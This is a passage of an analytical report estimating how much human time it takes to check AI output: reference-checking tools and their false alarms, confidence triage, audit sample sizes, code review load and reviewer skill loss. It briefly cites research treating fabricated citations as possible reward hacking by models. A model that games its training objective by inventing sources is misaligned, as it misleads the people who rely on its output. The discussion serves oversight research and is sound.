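Suppose software looks up 10,000 references, of which 0.5%, or 50, are fabricated. It flags 95% of the fabricated references and, by mistake, 2% of the real ones. The number that people have to review is

**R = N × (e × d + (1 − e) × f)**

As before, N is the number of references and e is the error rate. The detection rate d is the share of fabricated references that the software flags, and f is the share of real references that it flags. In this example, people review about 247 references instead of 10,000, and about 199 of them are false alarms.

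If a better model fabricates only 0.05% of its references, people still have to review about 205. That cuts fabrications by 90% but reviews by only 17%, because the software still flags 2% of the real references. Even if the model never fabricated anything, people would have 200 references to review. Once errors are rare, better lookup software saves more human time than a better model does.

Automatic lookup reduces the number of references people have to check by more than it reduces the time they spend checking. Looking up all 10,000 references at a minute each would take 167 hours. The 247 flagged references take longer than average because they have no clear match in any database. At 11 minutes each, they take 45 hours, compared with about four hours at a minute each.

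Screening should also make reviewers less likely to overlook fabrications. Nearly one in five flagged references is fabricated, compared with one in 200 in the full list, so the low-prevalence effect should be much weaker. This benefit shrinks as models improve. With the better model, only one flagged reference in 43 is fabricated, and reviewers may start to assume that every flag is a false alarm.

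If software wrongly flags 2% of real references, a paper with 39 references, all of them real, has about a 55% chance of having at least one flagged. So a journal editor can't reject a paper just because the software flagged something in it.

### How accurate current checkers are

Most of the tools researchers have tested raise far more false alarms than the one in the example. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared 13 checkers on 1,119 bibliographic entries, more than half of them faulty. They made most of the faulty entries themselves, by altering real references or having a language model invent new ones. Twelve of the checkers were language models that judged each entry from memory, and the other only tested whether the DOI worked. Kim and colleagues also tested models that could search databases, and their own tool, bibtex-updater.

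The table applies some of their measured rates to the example of 10,000 references.

| Checker | Faulty entries flagged | Real entries flagged | References to review if 0.5% are fabricated | References to review if 0.05% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool in the example | 95% | 2% | 247 | 205 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 418 | 375 |
| DOI test only | 22% | 4.3% | 439 | 431 |
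| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 48% | 5.0% | 521 | 502 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 92% | 16% | 1,648 | 1,614 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4,804 | 4,782 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 from memory | 91% | 70% | 7,030 | 7,021 |

A tenfold drop in fabrication hardly changes how many references people have to review, whichever checker they use. The choice of checker matters far more. Both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged more than 90% of the faulty entries, but people using DeepSeek would have over four times as many references to review.

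The best result came from a two-stage system. First, bibtex-updater compared each of the 1,119 entries with databases and settled 882. It passed the other 237 to a language model that could run further searches, and the system flagged any entry that neither could settle. Kim and colleagues call this result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. On a second set of entries, the system's false alarm rate was about two percentage points higher.

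Database access alone did not reduce a language model's false alarms. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real entries from memory and 48% when it could search. Kim and colleagues found that it tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, although no database covers everything. To isolate the effect, they searched three databases for every title and compared rules for combining the results. Flagging an entry if any database lacked the title caught 84% of faulty entries but also flagged 73% of real ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title flagged just 5% of real entries but caught only 25% of faulty ones, since many of these combined a real paper's title with the wrong authors or venue. With a further check for contradictory details, bibtex-updater caught 82% of faulty entries at about the same false alarm rate.

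The false alarm rate of a single checker can also change a great deal:

- On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 working from memory flagged 76% of real entries, up from 41% on older papers. Models working from memory often treat an unfamiliar paper as a fabricated one.
- Changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.
- Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of real entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. An editor who relied on it would have had about twice as many false alarms to review without having changed anything.

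Two smaller studies tested tools that anyone can use. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. Each tool caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 problematic references, but also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones. RefChecker missed one problematic reference and flagged 36 sound ones, about half. Some false alarms occurred because a tool misread the reference list in a PDF before looking anything up. The exact rates are uncertain with only three documents, but even the lowest false alarm rate, 28%, is 14 times the one in the example.

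In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on the 100 hallucinated NeurIPS citations that Ansari had classified. It labelled 66 as probably hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and it passed six as genuine. The test included no real references, so it didn't measure how often the checker raises false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have caught all 100. The fabricated titles often resembled real ones, but the listed authors almost never matched, so people who check by hand should compare the authors as well as the title.

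Detection rates may also fall as models improve. Kim and colleagues ran several checkers on citations from Walters and Wilder's 2023 study, and all of them caught a smaller share of GPT-4's faulty citations than of GPT-3.5's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 94% to 58%, and bibtex-updater's from 99% to 84%. They attribute this to GPT-4 inventing fewer works and more often garbling the details of real ones. The checker bibtex-updater caught all 139 wholly invented works.

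For now, people have to review what these tools flag, but there is little reason not to run them. Of the setups whose cost Kim and colleagues estimate, the most expensive is a language model with access to bibtex-updater, at about $13 per 1,000 references. At the $1 per lookup assumed earlier, having a person look up the same references would cost $1,000.

None of these tools does support checks, which made up more than 80% of the work in the earlier example of a typical paper.

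### Using confidence to choose what to check

People can't use a database lookup to check whether a source supports a claim. They may still be able to check less if the model gives each claim a confidence score and most of the errors are in low-scoring claims. The table shows how much they would have to review to leave no more than 1% of outputs wrong. It assumes that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they review, and that confidence scores follow normal distributions like those used earlier for suspicion.

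| AUC of the confidence scores | Share to review at a 5% error rate | Share to review at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 80% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 63% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 39% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 2% |

People have less to review here when the model makes fewer errors, because the acceptable number of undetected errors stays the same. Below a 1% error rate, they could skip the review. More informative confidence scores can save as much time as fewer errors. At a 5% error rate, raising the AUC from 0.65 to 0.90 cuts the share people have to review from 63% to 20%. That is a bigger reduction than they would get from lowering the error rate to 2% and keeping the AUC at 0.65.

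The most direct measurement of this saving is in *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), which tested four models on six tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting terms from fund documents, reconciling accounts and summarising long filings. Each model worked in three setups. In the first, it just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document didn't support an answer. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its own work.

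Ahuja used half of the cases to find a confidence cutoff that would keep the remaining errors under 1% if people reviewed every item below it. Ahuja then applied that cutoff to the other half, as a firm would after a pilot project.

| Setup | Accuracy before review | Share to review | Cases in which remaining errors stayed under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| With citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
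| With self-checking as well | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Citations and stated confidence halved the amount people had to review, even though accuracy was slightly lower than in the plain setup. This is good evidence that the error rate alone doesn't determine how much people have to check.

However, the 100% for the plain setup comes from Ahuja's assumption that people must review everything if a model states no confidence. Every model extracted every fixed term correctly, and a firm could learn this from a sample and stop reviewing that task. Even without a sample for each task, people could review items at random. At the average error rate of 5.2% in the setups with confidence scores, they would need to review about 81% of items to cut the remaining error rate to 1%. Compared with that, the confidence scores saved about 32 percentage points of review rather than 51.

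Self-checking took nearly twice as long as citations and confidence alone, and its extra saving is doubtful. Ahuja also calculated the smallest share that people could have reviewed if they had known in advance where the errors were. For the self-checking setup this was 47%, more than the 44% they would actually have reviewed, which suggests that the 44% is low partly because the setup let too many errors through. Ahuja describes self-checking as the only setup that broke the error limit, but the setup without it also exceeded the limit in three cases. A difference of one case in 20 could easily be due to chance.

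Ahuja acknowledges that the sample is too small for firm comparisons between setups. The documents for four of the tasks were also synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a firm might have to review more in practice.

When the models summarised real filings and cited passages from them, their confidence had an average AUC of 0.52, so it was barely better than chance at identifying wrong claims. People who check whether sources support a report's claims may therefore save very little work by starting with those the model marks as doubtful.

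### How much a clean sample proves

A random sample can show whether it is safe to skip the rest. If a share p of references is fabricated, the probability of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the checker needs a sample large enough that this probability would be at most 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p**

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Finding no errors in 300 checks supports an error rate below 1%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without an error. At one minute per check, that is five hours for 1% and 50 hours for 0.1%. Support checks at three minutes each would take 15 and 150 hours.

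A model that meets the target can still fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 contains at least one fabrication 78% of the time. After finding one fabrication in 300 checks, the checker can conclude only that the rate is below about 1.6%. Concluding that it is below 1% takes about 474 checks in total, with no second fabrication. Because missed errors weaken the evidence, a reviewer who overlooks 30% of fabrications needs about 430 clean checks instead of 300. Planting errors is one way to estimate that miss rate.

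The more damage a fabrication does, the lower the rate has to be. The earlier example had a break-even rate of 0.56%, which by this rule requires 540 clean lookups. If a fabrication does $5,000 of damage, the break-even rate is about 0.02% and the required sample is about 13,500 lookups. A lawyer who files a few briefs a month could never collect such a sample alone.

Comparing two models takes more checks still. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of checks per model is

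**n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Telling a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate takes about 2,300 checks per model, or 77 hours for both models at a minute per check. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 checks per model, or more than 780 hours for both, because errors are ten times rarer and people need about ten times as many checks to find enough of them. Users are therefore unlikely to notice from their own checking that a good model has become twice as reliable.

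An AI judge can reduce the number of human checks. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deciding which of two error rates is the true one. For each item, it chooses whether to ask an AI judge, a person, or the AI and then a person, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. The method accounts for the AI judge's error pattern and limits the probability of a wrong conclusion. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving was largest when human checks were neither very cheap nor very expensive. If nobody knows how often the AI judge errs, people have to label a pilot sample first.

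Checking a random sample measures the error rate but removes few errors. In the list of 10,000 references with 50 fabrications, a sample of 300 would contain one or two fabrications on average, leaving about 48 in the list. The measured rate also applies only to the kind of work sampled. GPT-4o's fabrication rate was several times higher for some mental disorders than for depression, so a sample that found no fabrications among references on depression would not justify skipping checks on the others.

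### Do better models become harder to audit?

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) argues that "better models are harder to audit" and presents this as a mathematical law. If that is right, people might never be able to justify checking less, because each better model would take more work to confirm as safe to trust.

The proof concerns calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Wang shows that when people check m randomly chosen answers from a model with error rate ε, the error in their estimate of its miscalibration is, in the worst case and leaving aside constants and a logarithmic factor,

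**δ ≈ (L × ε / m)^(1/3), so m ≈ L × ε / δ³**

The constant L limits how abruptly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. For a fixed margin δ, auditing a model takes fewer checks as its error rate falls. The number of checks rises only if people also demand a smaller margin as the model improves, an assumption Wang calls "meaningful verification".

The table sets L to 1 and ignores the constants, so only the ratios between the numbers matter.

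| Error rate | Margin for the calibration estimate | Checks, random answers | Checks, chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 12,500 | 250 |
| 1% | 2 points | 1,250 | 25 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 1,250,000 | 2,500 |

Wang's assumption is reasonable for some purposes, since a margin of two points is little use for telling whether a model is wrong 1% or 2% of the time. But a user who only needs to confirm that the error rate is below 1% needs the same 300 clean checks whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.01%, and is more likely to get a clean sample from the better model. The last column comes from another of Wang's results, that auditors need far fewer checks when they choose which confidence levels to test instead of taking answers at random.

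Calibration is also harder to measure than accuracy. Wang calculates that the smallest difference detectable on a benchmark of about 14,000 questions is 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration. People who only want to know how many references are fabricated therefore need a much smaller sample than the calibration formula implies.

Wang also proves that an AI judge can't reliably measure another model's calibration if it sees only the questions and the other model's answers. A well calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce the same text, and the judge would need the correct answers to tell them apart. This limit is more relevant to a judge that rates how plausible a citation sounds than to a checker that looks up each reference in a database. It doesn't cover the checker, because the database supplies outside evidence about whether the reference is real.

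The limit is also a worst case, and confidence can still be useful for triage. In Wang's own tests of three models, answers with higher confidence were more often right. This ordering is enough for triage, provided that people set the confidence cutoff using a sample of answers they have checked.

### Spreading the cost of an audit

The time an audit takes depends on how precise it has to be, whereas the time needed to check everything grows with the number of references. An audit of 3,000 references takes 50 hours. If a model then writes a million references of the same kind, the audit works out at less than a fifth of a second per reference. Someone with only 100 references could check them all in a thirtieth of the time the audit takes.

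Audits therefore make most sense for organisations that can share the results with many users, such as developers, publishers and libraries. They would have to audit separately for different subjects and for use with and without search. Twenty audits of 3,000 references each would take 1,000 hours, but spread over a million references, that is still only 3.6 seconds each. They would also have to repeat the audits for each new model version, since a newer model can fabricate more references than its predecessor, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Naser's tests.

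### What is left to check in a verified proof

In mathematics, a program called Lean can automatically check every step of a proof written as code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it.

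Such checks now take far less time. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need about 132,800 hours to translate one 166-page OpenAI paper into a form that Lean can check. The estimate assumes that a textbook page takes 40 hours and a research page takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's translation took 17 hours.

People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zeros satisfy the equation. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. An expert can usually compare the formal statement with the paper's easily, but sometimes the formal statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions.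 For the classification of finite simple groups, which describes the basic building blocks of symmetry, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most intricate ones.

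## What checking will cost over the next few years

Software can take over most lookups, but people ask AI for far more text and code than they used to, and much of it needs checks that software can't do. Studies from 2025 and 2026 of scientists and programmers give a rough idea of how much time the checking takes.

### Checking time in science

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, but this average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026).

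In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu's finding that 89% of the scientists who save time using AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Even if everyone spent the least that these answers allow, checking would take about 16% of the time saved, or a little over an hour for someone who saves seven hours a week.

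These are people's own estimates from a single survey, so they can't show whether checking took longer when models made more mistakes. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Reading an AI output is often a small part of the work of checking it. In the same survey, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as experiments and data collection. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown in 41% of cases and shrunk in about 25%. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that scientists in health and life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation, which in those fields can mean laboratory tests. Eliminating invented references from AI outputs would not shorten a clinical trial. Codreanu told Gamble that people will still have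 to validate results "at least in the short and medium term", even if models get very good.

Chat logs are more direct but narrower evidence, because they don't include checking outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

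### Checking time in software

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

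Each reviewer got about twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger. People increasingly approved changes without commenting, and automated reviewers eventually covered more pull requests than people did. In the formula for the verification burden, N roughly doubled for each reviewer, while the minutes per check probably fell. Approvals and timestamps don't show how long anyone spent reading, so the total time could have risen or fallen.

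The rate at which developers later had to undo or repair changes stayed flat, which is good evidence that the company could review each change less closely without an obvious loss of quality. But a flat rate on twice as many changes still means about twice as many faulty ones, and neither measure includes flaws that nobody has noticed.

Surveys suggest that programmers save time on almost everything except review:

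- In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said that AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review.
- *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers twice about six tasks. Reviewing was the only one for which the average answer did not show a saving.
- In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.
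- In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code written by AI agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

Code review takes considerable time. Of 14 engineers whose hours appear in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), nine spent at least six hours a week on review, including review of code that people had written. However, people who answer a survey about code review may be the ones with the most complaints about it.

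Reviewers also work differently when AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities from most to least time-consuming. Running the code had an average rank of 6.0 for human-written changes and 4.9 for AI-written ones. Running a program takes longer than skimming its code but gives much better evidence, as looking up a reference does.

Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Projects that adopted it processed human contributions faster, but they also received more pull requests, and those from bots took longer to merge. Overall, this meant more work for the people who maintain the projects. Most of these bots followed fixed rules, for example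 to update a program's components, so the result may not apply to AI agents.

The evidence on whether people are checking less is mixed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent-written pull requests that public GitHub projects merged without review has fallen steadily since about May 2025. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links AI involvement to shorter review delays in some groups of projects and longer ones in others. Yet Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. Reviewers may be covering more of the changes but reading each one less closely, or they may be commenting less because the code is better.

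### The case for a growing burden

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify AI output will become the main limit on economic growth. In their model, the cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

**cost of checking = wage × delay / experience**

The delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the output was right. It is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for an investment. More experienced reviewers can judge sooner, but they also earn more. If one reviewer has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, their check takes half as long but costs 50% more. The error rate is not part of this calculation, nor is it part of the formula for the verification burden.

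Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect it to widen because computing power can grow much faster than human time and experience. They also expect companies to use unchecked output, since each company keeps the gains while others bear much of the damage. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compares this to technical debt that will eventually come due.

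The argument is partly true by definition. In the model, a check that a machine can perform, such as running a test on a program, is ordinary production, not human verification. Human verification is therefore whatever machines can't yet check, so it remains scarce. How much of it remains is an empirical question that the model's equations don't answer. By this definition, most existence checks are already outside the bottleneck, but many support checks are not.

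In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) makes a narrower argument about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and a person is responsible for mistakes. Naito gives three reasons why reviewing need not become easier as models improve. The models' error rate never reaches zero. Greater accuracy may reduce the time it takes to judge an item, but not the time it takes to act on it, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. And people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

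Some of these reasons are stronger than others. An error rate above zero isn't enough to justify checking, because checking is no longer worthwhile once errors are rare enough. The low-prevalence effect is a serious problem for someone who skims, but much less serious for someone who looks things up. The point about follow-up work is the most convincing, since an editor who accepts twice as many papers has twice as many to edit and publish. That extra work comes from the greater output, though, not from checking it.

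Naito worries mainly about the volume of applications. If AI triples the number an agency receives and halves the share of harmful ones the agency approves, the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

When the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year, a one-time improvement only buys time:

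**years gained = ln(k) / ln(1 + g)**

Here g is the annual growth of the workload, and k is the factor by which an institution raises its capacity or cuts the work. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth, and permanently eliminating 95% of the work offsets 11.4 years. The formula assumes that capacity doesn't grow otherwise.

Naito therefore proposes limiting how much each person can submit and making long or complex submissions costlier. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years, but in most runs the delay disappeared if people learned to evade the complexity scoring within about six years. The input ranges were assumptions, so the simulations can't predict when any real institution will run out of reviewers.

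Naito also says the argument would no longer hold if people used generative AI less, if models stopped improving, or if machines could verify a growing share of the output. Only the last looks likely in the next few years.

### The case for a shrinking burden

Automatic lookup has already removed most of the work of existence checks where people use it. In the earlier example of 10,000 references, it cut the time from 167 to 45 hours. By Naito's formula, growth in the workload would cancel a saving of that size in about five years at 30% a year, and in just under two if the workload doubles every year.

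But lookup can save more work over time. Most of the remaining work comes from false alarms, which publishers and database companies can reduce by completing their records, even if language models don't improve. If the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, people would review 97 of the 10,000 references instead of 247.

Better confidence signals could also save work on checks that need judgement. Today's signals are weak on some of the tasks where people most need them, such as summarising long filings. Yet the probe in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* suggests that models may contain useful information that doesn't appear in their answers. If developers could pass that information on, it might save reviewers more work than a lower error rate would.

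AI reviewers could do some of the remaining checking. Catalini and colleagues object that an AI reviewer tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 1% of the claims are still wrong. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce this to 0.2% if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, but would catch nothing more if it missed exactly the same errors. Shared blind spots therefore limit the value of adding similar reviewers, but the first one is still useful. A reviewer that can run code or search a database also has evidence that the original model may have lacked.

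At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rate of repairs did not rise as automated review expanded. The study can't show that the AI reviewers caused this, because the models that wrote the code improved over the same period. Which of the two was responsible makes little difference to whether the burden of checking shrinks.

People can also stop checking for good reasons. If a check costs $1 and catches 90% of errors, and the error rate is 0.5%, the check is worth doing only when an undetected error would do more than about $222 of damage. At an error rate of 0.0625%, the damage has to exceed about $1,780. Lawyers would still check every case they cite, but somebody preparing a talk for colleagues could reasonably stop looking up references. In many everyday uses, an error would do much less damage than either amount.

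Some fields can automate nearly the whole process. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can test a hypothesis entirely on computers, limited only by computing power and data. Software can check a mathematician's proof, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein in the laboratory.

These arguments are strongest for the effort of checking each output. They are weaker for the total effort, because easier checking can attract more work, as Xu and colleagues found.

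### Reviewers who lose practice

A smaller burden has a cost of its own if reviewers lose the skill to check without help. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much practice and training to give its staff. They use the same measure of sensitivity, d′, as the theory of rare errors. Independent sources of evidence add up in its square:

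**d′² = baseline + human skill + checker**

Gan and Gan set the baseline, which is what people can detect without special training, at 0.25. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker keeps a good deal of human skill, while one with a strong checker gives up most of it, because skill adds little as long as the checker works.

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Human skill kept | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later, still without it |
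|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

All the detection rates assume that reviewers flag 5% of correct items by mistake. Reviewers miss almost no errors with the strong checker (d′² = 16.73). Without it, d′² drops to 0.73 and they miss nearly four errors in five, although retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods.

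The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Gan and Gan chose the parameters behind these numbers for illustration, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

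A 2025 study that Gan and Gan cite found that after several centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, doctors working without it detected precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in doctors' effort could also explain the drop. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

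New reviewers may also become scarcer. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which AI does entry-level work and fewer people gain the experience they would later need to check it. They cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Some regulators already require practice. To keep an active licence, American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Practice takes staff time, which adds to the cost of checking even when the checker works perfectly. In Gan and Gan's simulation, ensuring that staff could always detect half the errors without the strong checker raised the organisation's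 costs by about 15%.

A cheaper stopgap is to accept more false alarms while the checker is failing. When the strong checker first fails, the organisation using it detects 21.5% of errors if reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct items, and 50.6% if they wrongly flag 20%.

Skill loss matters little for looking up references, which almost anyone can learn to do in an afternoon. It matters much more for judging whether a study supports a medical claim or whether a program is secure, and software will probably take over those checks last.

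### What happens if volume grows eightfold

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a large publisher receives 10,000 references a month, of which 0.5% are fabricated. Volume then doubles every year, so that after three years it receives 80,000 a month, of which 0.0625% are fabricated. The publisher has 50 fabricated references to find each month in both cases, but the time needed to look up every reference by hand, at a minute each, would rise from 167 hours a month to 1,333.

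With software that catches 95% of fabrications, the work depends mainly on false alarms and on how long each flagged reference takes.

| Scenario | References a month | Fabricated | False alarm rate | References to review | Minutes each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50 | 2% | 247 | 11 | 45 |
| Better model, same volume | 10,000 | 6 | 2% | 206 | 11 | 38 |
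| Better model, eight times the volume | 80,000 | 50 | 2% | 1,647 | 11 | 302 |
| More false alarms | 80,000 | 50 | 5% | 4,045 | 11 | 742 |
| Fewer false alarms | 80,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 447 | 11 | 82 |
| Fewer false alarms and quicker reviews | 80,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 447 | 3 | 22 |

A model that fabricates references an eighth as often saves the publisher only seven hours if volume stays the same. If volume also grows eightfold, checking time rises almost sevenfold. To keep the number of flagged references at 247, the publisher would need software with a false alarm rate of about 0.25%, an eighth of the original, because the rate has to fall as fast as the number of references grows.

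In the hopeful case, shown in the last row, the publisher handles eight times as many references in half the time, even though its software still flags 400 real references a month. To do this, it would need software that shows an editor the closest match and the conflicting details, so that most decisions take three minutes.

Support checks take far more hours. At 1.55 claims per reference, there are 15,500 claims to check for 10,000 references and 124,000 for 80,000. At three minutes per claim, checking all of them would take 775 hours at first and 6,200 later. The next table repeats the earlier triage calculation for these volumes, with the same 1% limit on claims that are still wrong after review.

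| Claims a month | Unsupported before review | AUC of confidence | Share to review | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,500 | 20% | 0.50 | 95% | 736 |
| 124,000 | 5% | 0.50 | 80% | 4,960 |
| 124,000 | 5% | 0.80 | 38.6% | 2,390 |
| 124,000 | 2% | 0.80 | 12.5% | 770 |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% barely reduces the share people have to review, because even 5% is far above the limit. The hours return to about where they started only if errors fall tenfold and confidence signals also get much better. The time each check takes matters just as much. If software highlighted the relevant passage and cut a check to one minute, every figure in the last column would fall by two thirds.

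A publisher could also limit the total number of wrong claims instead of the rate. The 1% limit allows 155 wrong claims a month at the lower volume and 1,240 at the higher one. To keep the total to 155, a publisher would have to review about 64% of the claims in the last row, which would take nearly 4,000 hours. The rate matters to someone reading a single paper, but the total may matter more for a medical database or a court system, where all the errors accumulate.

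### Four forecasts to the end of 2028

These forecasts and probabilities are this report's own judgement and don't come from its sources. Each forecast is about a measurement that somebody could repeat, and it can be checked only if somebody does.

| Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| In 2028, fewer than one in 277 biomedical papers will contain a fabricated reference | 65% | A repeat of the Lancet audit by the same method |
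| By the end of 2028, the cited pages will support at least 90% of the claims from at least one deep research agent | 60% | The 130 questions and scoring rules that Onweller and colleagues used |
| In 2028, at least 35% of scientists who save time with AI will spend more than a quarter of that time checking it | 70% | A repeat of the survey by Codreanu and colleagues |
| By the end of 2028, a company with at least 500 developers will have merged most of its pull requests over a full quarter without human review | 80% | Published company records or a study based on them |

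In early 2026, one in 277 papers contained fabricated references. That rate may fall, because growth already seemed to be slowing by then, newer models with search rarely invent papers, and publishers can screen references cheaply. A fall isn't more likely because papers take months to appear, researchers copy fabricated references from each other, and the number of AI-assisted papers may keep rising quickly.

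The best model in the original test scored 77% on support. Scores could rise in two years, because AI changes quickly and developers can train models against an automatic judge of support. But newer models did not always score higher, and the test is so strict that even a careful report might not reach 90%.

The forecast about scientists allows for a fall from the current 46%. AI will probably save them more time by 2028, and the checks that remain will include slow ones such as experiments. Growing trust in AI could prove the forecast wrong. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, one developer recalled being far more cautious and checking more facts six months earlier. Scientists could also start to check less, whether or not the models are reliable enough to justify it.

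People seem more likely to give up routine review for code than for any other kind of work. Tests can catch many errors, developers can often reverse a bad change quickly, and at the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers already covered more pull requests than people did. The trend in public GitHub projects points the other way, and customers in regulated industries may insist on a human signature. But the forecast would be met if just one large company gave up routine review of code and let somebody publish the numbers.
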